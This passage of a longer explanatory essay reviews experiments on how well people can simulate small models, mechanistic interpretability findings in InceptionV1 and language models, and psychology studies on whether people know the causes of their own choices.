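Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, set exercises like this for 1,000 people, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, in random order. A logistic regression is a linear model that converts its total into a number between 0 and 1. Here, anything of at least 0.5 meant "yes". The networks had only three units in a hidden layer.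 (The paper's text mentions one such layer, but the example it prints has two.)

The inputs were meaningless numbers, so nobody could use outside knowledge. For the regression and the network, participants did the arithmetic in an on-screen form with a blank for each result. They first worked out the model's answer for one set of inputs. Then one input changed slightly, and they had to give the new answer. They could see their earlier working, but the form had no blanks for doing it again. Someone guessing would be right half the time on either question.

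Slack and colleagues analysed the 930 people who said they had really tried and who passed a simple addition check.

| Model | Worked out the answer | Answered the "what if" question | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

With a form to guide them, people could calculate a tiny network's output about as well as a regression's, and the small gap between the two could be chance. They were worse at predicting the effect of changing an input, and their 54% for networks was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. This may be because the effect of raising an input in a network depends on which units are on, as in the cat-and-dog example, whereas in a regression it always pushes the total in the same direction. So a person can work out a network's output correctly for one case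 and still not know what it will do in a similar one.

Some participants spent more than 30 minutes on a single network, although these networks had at most a few dozen parameters. Slack and colleagues suspected that people kept going because they feared losing their pay, and thought that someone under time pressure would give up. The researchers had planned to include models with ten inputs, but cut the maximum to five after seeing how long people took in a pilot.

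Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model, including small ones such as looking up a stored number. In one tree, an input that reached an answer after five levels took 17 operations, and one that reached it after ten took 32. People took longer as the count rose for every type of model, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which led the researchers to suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. But no tree or regression in the study required that many operations, so the cause could be the number of operations or something specific to networks.

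The scores probably understate what a careful person could do. Nearly a quarter of the answers were wrong even with the decision tree, which requires only following a diagram. Slack and colleagues acknowledged that some participants may not have understood the instructions for the other two models.

### What slows people down

Counting operations treats every step as equally hard. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested whether some kinds of complexity are harder for people than others. They wrote sets of rules by hand to imitate what a machine-learning system might produce, and told participants that the rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of aliens. A rule might say that if an alien is calm and the weather is sunny, it wants vegetables and grains. Participants had no prior knowledge of aliens to rely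 on, so they had to use the rules.

The rule sets varied in three ways, with separate groups of participants for each:

- length, from 2 to 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each conclusion
- the number of new concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recur through the rules, from 1 to 5
- repetition, with the same condition appearing from 2 to 5 times

In experiments by Lage and colleagues, participants had to choose something an alien would like, check a recommendation, or say whether a change in circumstances would alter their verdict on a recommendation. The team recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but analysed the answers of only 367. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions, many apparently because they were rushing through for the money.

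Each extra line added about one second to the time for a correct answer, each extra term in a conclusion about two, and each new concept about six. Repetition had no reliable effect. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because the instructions told people to put accuracy before speed. In pilot studies, asking people to hurry made them much less accurate. As with Slack's networks, questions about a change were harder. People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them than to choose a recommendation, and got more of them wrong.

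In the most surprising result, participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules defined a recurring combination once, gave it a name and then used the name. Lage and colleagues had expected them to be faster. But the participants had only just met the names and had to look each one up, which meant reading two lines instead of one. A doctor reading "hypertension" doesn't have to look it up. The result therefore doesn't rule out that people could master a large network by learning its parts as chunks. The experiment measured how much a new concept slows people at first, and people would need to use the same concepts for much longer to show whether that delay goes away.

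Layout also affects how well people can follow a model. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared several ways of presenting a classifier. According to Lage and colleagues, people given a credit-scoring task preferred decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid, and were more accurate with them. Lage and colleagues also cite a 1992 experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, which found that people playing games preferred trees to tables. The most readable format may therefore depend on the task.

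For mathematical formulas, the kind of operation matters much more than the length. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 2,672 answers from 334 people, through university departments, Twitter and a Reddit forum for casual mathematics. Half the questions asked people to estimate a formula's output or pick out its graph. The other half asked how the formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether its value stays within limits. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence and fitted this equation to the result, as a percentage:

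score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4a − 4.5c

Here ℓ is the formula's length, n the number of operations, a the number of operations beyond ordinary arithmetic (such as sines, roots and powers), and c the number of times one of those sits directly inside another. Adding "+ 3" to a formula lowers its score by 0.9 points, because it adds two symbols, one of them an operation. Taking the sine of an expression lowers the score by 4.1 points. If the expression is itself a sine or a root, the drop is 8.6 points, about the same as for nine or ten additions.

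The evidence is too weak to conclude that deep neural networks will be very hard to follow, although the equation seems to predict this because they consist of nested operations. The survey didn't include max(0, x), which is much easier to work out than a sine, and the equation accounts for only about half of the variation in the scores.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

People might want to understand a model for several reasons, including to predict its output, to follow its predictions when they are worth following, and to notice when it is badly wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured separately whether people could do each of these. Across four experiments, 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

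The simplest version of the model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version of the model used eight features, including the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the model looked on the screen. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model.

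People who could see the two-feature formula were clearly best at predicting the model's output, but people who saw all eight coefficients did worse than those who saw no formula.

On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to adopt its price every time, but they didn't. People who could see a simple formula gave estimates about as far from the model's prices as people with a hidden eight-feature model. In the first experiment, those who saw the formula reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model on a five-point scale but didn't follow it more closely, and in the second experiment the difference in confidence was not significant. The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction after making a guess. Someone who guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000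 has moved halfway. People didn't move further when they saw the simple formula, or when they were told that the hidden model's prices came from a human expert.

To test whether people noticed errors, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it prices the apartment at $1,516,000, which is far too high. Although the formula showed why the price was too high, people who could see it corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

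The two-feature formula priced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms at $1,190,000, though it had sold for $649,000. People with no model came closer to the sale price than people with one. Among those with a model, people who saw the formula did worse than people who didn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at catching the mistakes. The fourth experiment tested the explanation directly by warning half of its 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again did worse than people who didn't, but with it there was no significant difference between them.

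Distraction is a more likely explanation for the earlier results than the influence of the formula's price. In those experiments, people who understood the formula first predicted its high price, and that number stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. The fourth experiment left out the prediction step, and the disadvantage remained for people without the warning.

These results count against the common assumption that people who can read a model will catch its errors, but they don't show that reading a model is useless for finding errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the trick apartments after seeing from the coefficients that the formula overvalued extra bathrooms, and they point out that this would have been much harder with a black box. The researchers were looking for faults, while the participants were pricing a dozen apartments for a flat payment of at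 most $2.50.

### Minutes of practice

These experiments used tiny models, mostly lay participants and short sessions, which limits their use in the argument about neural networks. The results show how well a newcomer can simulate a small model by hand, but they provide little evidence about what an engineer might understand after working on one network for six months.

Practice may help people follow a model. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, participants guessed each price before seeing the model's prediction. People with the two-feature formula soon began guessing closer to the predictions, presumably because they had learned how much the formula added for each bathroom and square foot. The researchers considered this a design flaw and changed the procedure, but it is also evidence that people can learn a small model within one session. The pilot doesn't show how much people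 could learn of a model with more than two coefficients, let alone one with 100 million parameters.

Slack and colleagues regard their tasks as a minimum, so a model shouldn't count as interpretable even for a single case if people fail the tasks on it. This standard suits their example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a computer, because the lawyer needs to check that the score is correct and ask whether a small change in the facts would alter it. But it makes less sense as a general minimum, since Pomerleau found out where his Humvee would fail without working through any of his network's calculations.

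Studies that followed experts for months would be expensive, and researchers who compare interpretable models often leave people out altogether. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 methods on 216 data sets, with more than 700,000 training runs and no human participants. They used tree size, or the sparsity of a linear model, as a stand-in for readability, because human judgements are subjective and hard to compare across types of model. This is reasonable for a very large comparison of accuracy, but *Comprehensibility of classification trees* had already warned that measures based only on a model's complexity are too simple. Lage's participants show why, because one new concept added as much to their time as five or six extra lines.

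### Language models in place of people

Another way to save money is to replace the participants with a language model. Researchers show the language model some of a classifier's decisions and an explanation of how the classifier works, then ask the language model to predict the classifier's decisions on new texts. If its predictions improve, the explanation is supposed to be useful. ConSim, a 2025 test of this kind, ranked explanation methods.

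In September 2026, two of its developers and other researchers reported in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026) that the substitute participants can get good scores without using the explanations. They asked four language models to predict the output of classifiers that sort texts, for example by the profession of the person described or by the mood expressed. The classifier had been wrong on half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the correct category would score 50%. Given only the task and the names of the categories, the language models scored above 70% on several data sets. They must therefore have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, probably because the same texts misled both.

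Adding explanations raised the scores only slightly for three of the language models and lowered them for the fourth. Two methods gave very different explanations of a classifier that sorts biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, but the average score was 71.2% with either. One method listed "teeth" and "Dentistry" as signs of a dentist, while the other listed words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist.

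ConSim's remedy was to hide the names of the categories behind labels such as "Class_1", so that the language model had to learn what they meant, but this created a different problem. Poché and colleagues wrote an explanation that revealed only which profession or mood each label stood for, and it beat every genuine method even though it contained no information about how the classifier reaches its decisions. Lage's aliens and Slack's meaningless numbers avoid both problems because participants have no prior knowledge that could replace the model's rules.

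The finding is fairly narrow. The language models had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, and larger models might make better use of what they read. Explanations helped most when the categories were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, so the language models couldn't do well just by classifying the text themselves. Poché and colleagues recommend using harder tasks like these and including more of the classifier's mistakes in the test cases.

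## What has been found inside trained networks

People in those experiments had minutes with a model, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability can spend months on a single network. Their results are the most direct test of the premise that no accurate description of a large network is much shorter than its list of parameters. If they can describe part of a network briefly and correctly, the premise is false for that part. Any such description should be judged by how much of the network's behaviour it covers and whether it is faithful, meaning that the network computes its output in the way described.

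### Ten units that respond to curves

One of the best-studied cases in vision is a group of ten units in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier from about 2014 with 6.8 million parameters. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying networks the way biologists study cells, one unit and sometimes one weight at a time. They claimed that units usually respond to things people can describe, and that the weights between them form circuits people can read as algorithms. They called these claims speculative. The work is early and the network is small by current standards, but the work is unusually easy to follow from the pixels to the weights.

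To find out what each unit responds to, the researchers first used feature visualisation. A program calculates how to change each pixel of a picture to raise a chosen unit's output, adjusts the pixels slightly, and repeats. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. For these ten units the result was always a curve, even when the researchers rewarded the program for producing varied pictures. Each unit responded most strongly to curves in a different orientation.

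A picture designed to excite a unit reveals little about its ordinary behaviour. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) therefore examined how unit 379, one of the ten, responded to photographs from ImageNet. It fired for about 11% of them. The photographs that excited it most had curves in its preferred orientation, and curves that were too flat or slightly tilted excited it less. Its total was furthest below zero for curves turned more than 45 degrees away from that orientation.

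Many of the photographs that most strongly activated the unit were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers traced its total input to the signals from the layer below and found that these came from the curves.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing how the unit had responded to them. When the unit fired strongly, the picture almost always contained a suitable curve. But strong responses were rare, and the unit often fired weakly at pictures in which he saw no curve. To decide how much the weak responses mattered, the team multiplied the strength of each response by how often it occurred. For example, if a unit fires at 100 on 1% of pictures and at 5 on another 10%, the strong responses contribute 1 and the weak ones 0.5, so two-thirds of its output comes from strong responses. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted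 for 55% of unit 379's output.

The team attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and noise. They had some evidence for this, because tracing the signals back revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and he had started to see afterimages from looking at so many curves. However, they proposed this explanation only after the blind labelling had given the 55% figure.

The researchers ran more controlled tests with drawn curves. Some curves raised the units' responses to as much as 24 standard deviations above average, and changing the colour or brightness made little difference. When the researchers rotated a picture, one unit gradually stopped firing as the next started. However, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change a unit's response by several standard deviations. The description "it detects curves" therefore summarises what a unit usually does well,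 but it predicts the unit's exact response to a new picture less reliably.

### Reading the weights

The layer below contains smaller and cruder curve detectors. A grid of 25 weights, five by five, connects each of these to each of the later ones, with one weight for each position in the picture. Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights in such a grid lie along a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. An invented grid for an arch might look like this:

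```
 0   2   3   2   0
 2  -1  -1  -1   2
 0  -1  -1  -1   0
 0   0   0   0   0
 0   0   0   0   0
```

Suppose a photograph contains an arch, and the early detector outputs 1 at each of the five positions with positive weights. The later unit's total is 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11, so it fires. If the arch is two rows lower, the same five outputs are multiplied by weights of −1, −1, −1, 0 and 0. The total is −3, so the unit does not fire. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arch, so a curve bending the wrong way also lowers the total.

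The pattern of weights in a curve detector rotates with the orientation of the curve it responds to. Someone who understands the weights for one orientation therefore understands the others, which makes the whole family a chunk in the psychologists' sense. The next layer also uses the curve detectors sensibly, to build units that respond to circles, spirals and rounded surfaces. Olah and colleagues said they did not know what the many smaller weights do.

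They read larger circuits in the same way. One circuit, spanning four layers, recognises dogs' heads. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, each of which inhibits the other, and a later unit responds to both. Another group of units responds to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. The researchers hadn't expected these units and were confused by them at first.

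### A replacement built by hand

Olah then tested the account of the curve detectors by setting every weight of a new network by hand, and Cammarata extended the work. If they had misunderstood the circuit, the new network probably would not have worked. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hand-set and trained units responded similarly to drawn curves across a range of sizes and orientations.

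The hand-built network has about 50,000 parameters, but its design can be described briefly. Edge filters feed line detectors, lines and edges feed small curve detectors, and lines and small curves feed larger ones, with rotated copies at each stage. Because of the copies, a person has to learn only a small fraction of the 50,000 numbers. The premise that there is no short description is therefore false for at least the main part of this mechanism in InceptionV1. The hand-built network handled different colours and textures less well than the original, so the short description leaves out some of what makes the trained units work on real photographs.

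The ten units are a tiny share of the network's roughly 7,000. The team expected to spend a week on them and spent months. Even at a week for every ten units, the whole network would take more than 13 years. In response to this worry, Cammarata and colleagues wrote that people can see the main function of most families of units at a glance, and that they had understood the basics of the curve detectors that quickly themselves. But people can see only what a unit responds to at a glance. It took months to understand the computation behind that response well enough to rebuild it.

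### Why one unit responds to several things

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share some subtle feature and concluded that they don't. If one unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 combinations, and nobody can interpret it by itself.

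Their explanation is superposition, which means that the network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. Suppose a layer has four units and each feature switches on two. Four units form six pairs, so the layer can represent six features, and each unit takes part in three of them. A later layer can tell which feature is present by checking which pair is on. The method fails when two features appear together. For example, all four units are on if the features use pairs 1-2 and 3-4, but also if they use pairs 1-3 and 2-4. Superposition therefore works best for features that seldom occur in the same picture.

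One layer of InceptionV1 contains a unit that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this leaves more units free for other tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

#### Sparse autoencoders

If features are mixed in this way, researchers need some method of separating them. The most popular has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the outputs of one layer of the first. It turns the layer's outputs x into a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild the outputs from that list:

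f = max(0, Ax + a)

x̂ = Bf + b

A, B, a and b are the parameters of the autoencoder. Training reduces both the difference between x and the rebuilt x̂ and the sum of the entries in f. Keeping the sum small pushes most entries to zero, so only a few are active for any one picture. In the example with four units, a successful autoencoder would have six entries in f, one for each feature, and people could examine them one at a time.

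*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the network's early layers. The ten original curve detectors covered some orientations poorly. The autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled in gaps and could not have been found by looking at individual units. They also split some polysemantic units into simpler parts. This is good evidence that looking at individual units misses some features, and that part of what looked incomprehensible was a mixture of simpler parts.

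The weakness is the error, x − x̂. Suppose x is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the autoencoder rebuilds it as (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0). The first two values are slightly too low, partly because training penalises large entries in f, and the third should be 0. Small errors like these can matter a lot because every later layer works on the result. The usual test is to replace x with x̂ and measure how much worse the network performs. When Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this to GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million entries, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. An explanation based on those entries leaves out whatever accounts for that loss in performance.

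#### Cutting connections

Another way to get a shorter description is to remove everything a network doesn't need for one category. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, researchers pruned connections and scored how well the remaining circuit could replace the original category unit. The typical circuit needed only 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned score. In a network with 100 million connections, that would still leave 5 million, far too many to read, but the result suggests that much of a network is irrelevant to any one category.

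A circuit can also perform well without being faithful to the full network. With about 13% of the connections left, the typical circuit's best score was 188% of the full network's. The researchers suspect that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between categories, and that pruning removes some of that inhibition. If so, the circuit scores well partly because it works differently from the full network, and someone who studied only the circuit would miss how the network handles these conflicts.

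### Are larger vision networks easier to interpret?

There was some reason to hope that larger networks would be clearer, because a network with more units has less need to mix features. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks, from GoogLeNet to one with 89 million parameters, close to the 100 million of the original argument. Some had learned from about a million ImageNet pictures and others from 400 million.

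For each unit, participants saw nine pictures that excited it strongly and nine that did not. They then saw two new photographs and had to say which excited the unit more. More than 1,900 people on Mechanical Turk gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of these passed the researchers' quality checks.

With real photographs as the examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, where guessing would give 50%. They would score roughly the same if they knew the answer 60% of the time and guessed otherwise. People did no better with networks that had more parameters or had been trained on more pictures. They did slightly worse with the two newest designs than with GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Feature visualisation, the method that had first revealed the curve detectors, produced pictures that were less useful than real photographs for every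 network.

The 80% also came from the easiest possible version of the task, which used the two photographs in all of ImageNet that excited the unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Scores fell sharply, and with feature visualisations they were close to chance. People could often recognise what a unit responds to most, but were poor at predicting how it responds to less extreme pictures.

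These results count against the expectation that larger networks would be easier to understand. They also give only limited support to the view that size makes networks incomprehensible, because a thirteenfold increase in parameters made little difference. Participants also judged single units after a few practice trials. If features are spread across many units, as the work on superposition suggests, a network could have clear features and still do badly on this test. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that other methods of explanation might give different results.

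### Tracing computations in language models

Most of the recent work has been on language models, which are much larger than InceptionV1. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a replacement for part of a model, built from features like those of a sparse autoencoder, and used it to graph which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

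A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas first activated features for Texas, and those led to "Austin". When researchers tested this explanation by replacing the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a plausible story about the answer, because the explanation predicted the result of a change that nobody had made before.

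In a small research model, the best replacement chose the same next word as the original on only about half of the test texts. To study a particular answer, the researchers added a correction for the replacement's error and held fixed the model's pattern of attention, which determines what information it carries from one word to another. The resulting graphs can't be used to explain why the model attended to the words it did. The researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

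Other researchers disagreed about how much to expect from this approach. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in the same month that it would put less work into sparse autoencoders because they had not beaten simpler methods on a practical task. When the team tried to use them to detect harmful intentions in users' requests, a simple linear classifier trained directly on the model's internal signals did better, particularly on kinds of request missing from the training data. The team still considered autoencoders useful for exploring a model, and its objection did not concern whether the features are real.

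*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed the errors of sparse autoencoders among many unsolved problems. Researchers still had no agreed way to divide a network into parts and no standard method of checking an explanation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, he argued that the field was close to a breakthrough and needed more researchers quickly, before AI systems became too powerful for people to remain ignorant of how they work. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most of a model's problems by 2027. But Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and he thought even a small one might contain a billion. At best, it had found about 3% of them, and researchers would still have to work out how the features interact.

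### The part of a language model that can be put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the internal signals that a language model can put into words. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they worked out which change in the model's internal signals makes it more likely to say that word, now or later. They averaged this over 1,000 texts to capture a general tendency rather than the particulars of one sentence. They could then list the words that, by this measure, the model was most ready to say at any point in a new text.

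The lists often contain steps that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, then 49. When a model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider".

To test whether the model was using these words, the researchers replaced the signal for one word with the signal for another and changed nothing else. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. They ran the same kind of test on larger sets of questions.

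| What the researchers exchanged | Trials | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Unspoken step in a two-step question, Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 54% |
| The same, Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 70% |
| The same, Opus 4.5 | 50 | 70% |
| A word used in 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language | 192 | 40% |
| The same, at double strength | 192 | 53% |

Most failures in the last two rows occurred when the original word was only weakly present in the list. Numbers were especially hard to swap, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or represents them in a form that their method does not detect.

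The signals that correspond to words never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, a measure of how much a model's internal signals differ from one place in a text to another. This share doesn't measure their influence on the model's behaviour, because a small signal can have a large effect. In one experiment on 90 two-step questions, the researchers divided their representation of the unspoken step into a part made of these word signals and a much larger remainder. Exchanging the word signals changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Exchanging the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also stopped it from altering the word signals.

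Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the strongest word signals. Under the heaviest suppression, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but it could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a sentence was grammatical or positive in mood about as well as before. In another test, the researchers replaced the signal for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while a model processed a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it.

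The model barely needed the readable signals to classify a text as positive or negative. The method works best on reasoning in several steps and offers much less insight into the quick sorting that an image classifier does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the readable part to the thoughts people can report, and the rest to the brain's unnoticed work of adjusting posture and recognising words.

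Gurnee and colleagues describe their method as imperfect. It covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses in a single unit, usually a short word or part of one, and it produces mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers. Most of the experiments are on Anthropic's own models, though anyone can look at similar lists for some open models. Anthropic also published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which includes contributions from outside experts such as the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of the brain inspired much of the work. Invited comments are useful criticism, but they are weaker evidence than another group repeating the experiments.

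### What would count as a full description

A full description of a classifier would have to do at least the following:

- predict the category for any picture, including pictures that the network gets wrong
- name the parts of the network that produce the result, and predict what happens when someone changes them
- leave nothing important in an unexplained remainder, so that a network rebuilt from the description would perform as well as the original
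- be short and orderly enough for people to learn, even if it filled several textbooks and took a team

No large network has a description like this. Neither does InceptionV1, although it has only 6.8 million parameters and researchers have studied its internals for years. Its curve detectors come closest, since researchers rebuilt them from a short plan, but they are only ten of about 7,000 units, and the copy was worse with colours and textures. In language models, researchers can trace some computations and change the answers by intervening, with success rates often between 40% and 70%.

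Good descriptions of each part of a network may also combine into a poor description of the whole. Suppose researchers could explain each of ten layers well enough to predict its output correctly 95% of the time. If the errors were independent and any one error made the final prediction wrong, the researchers would predict the network's final output correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). In a real network, the errors may cancel out or be much worse on unusual pictures, so researchers have to test the combined description.

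The evidence supports partial descriptions of some mechanisms, which is enough to show that at least some trained networks contain structure that people can learn. Whether that structure extends to most of what a large network does is still unknown, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about descriptions of whole models remain reasonable. Someone deciding this year whether to rely on a classifier with 100 million parameters can't get a full account of its steps, but may be able to get a tested account of one mechanism that matters for the decision.

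## Experiments on how opaque human perception is

The likeness claim starts from the idea that people don't know how they see. Hinton's "2" supports that idea with one demonstration. Psychologists have gathered more systematic evidence, mostly by controlling what causes someone's choice and then asking that person to explain the choice.

### Asking people for their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a stall where 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers like to look at everything before deciding. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no, and many looked worried by the question.

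In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name a detergent, among other things. On average, memorising a related pair raised the frequency of the expected answer (in this case, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they gave reasons such as Tide being the best-known detergent or their mothers using it.

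Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most people then solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which helped nobody. All of them said the twirling had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

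Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked for their reasons, they judge which causes would be plausible rather than recalling what went on in their minds. This judgment feels to them like introspection.

Nisbett and Wilson listed several weaknesses in the evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A reason can also be true but incomplete. If the word pairs raised the expected answers from 10% to 20%, about half the people who gave those answers would have given them anyway, so a student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have been right.

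### When people get their reasons right

Critics of Nisbett and Wilson often point out that people are sometimes right about why they did something. If a stranger hits you and you dislike him, you know why. Nisbett and Wilson accepted this but argued that you would be right because the cause is obvious, and that a bystander could give the same explanation.

Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Women read a job applicant's file and rated her on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who saw no file, guessed how such facts would influence their own ratings. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

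| Rating | Match between readers' reports and the real influences | Match between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but outsiders did just as well (0.98). The low figures in the first column are rough because there were only five facts to compare. The agreement with outsiders means that a correct explanation is poor evidence of introspection, though the readers may still have had inner knowledge, since two people can reach the same answer in different ways.

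Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be fairly accurate where they have learned explicit rules, such as when a mechanic decides whether a car has ignition trouble. They also granted that people might do better if interrupted mid-thought or coached in introspection. Psychologists who defend verbal reports put most weight on what people say while working on a problem, and much less on the reasons they give when asked afterwards.

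These experiments are about choices and judgements. Nisbett and Wilson thought research had already settled the question for perception, by finding that people have almost no conscious awareness of how it works. They considered it absurd to ask someone how much she had relied on converging lines to judge depth. People usually admit that they don't know how they perceive something, but they readily explain their choices, and those explanations may be wrong.

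### Defending a choice nobody made

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group of people had misreported their reasons, but usually not that any particular person had. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to show this for individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

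Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The total rises to no more than 26% if everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something is included. People noticed somewhat more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but no more when the two faces were very different.

Most of them explained the choice they hadn't made. Three raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some were plainly invented. Johansson and colleagues give the example of someone who picks a blonde woman and then says it was for her dark hair. Others clearly referred to the original face, such as one that praised a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn.

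Petter Johansson told BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought psychologists had cited constantly but hardly developed. Vogel, Hall and colleagues produced the reverse effect in *The right face at the wrong place* (2024). They got people to reject the outcome they had wanted by making it appear to come from a wrong movement, and this changed people's later preferences.

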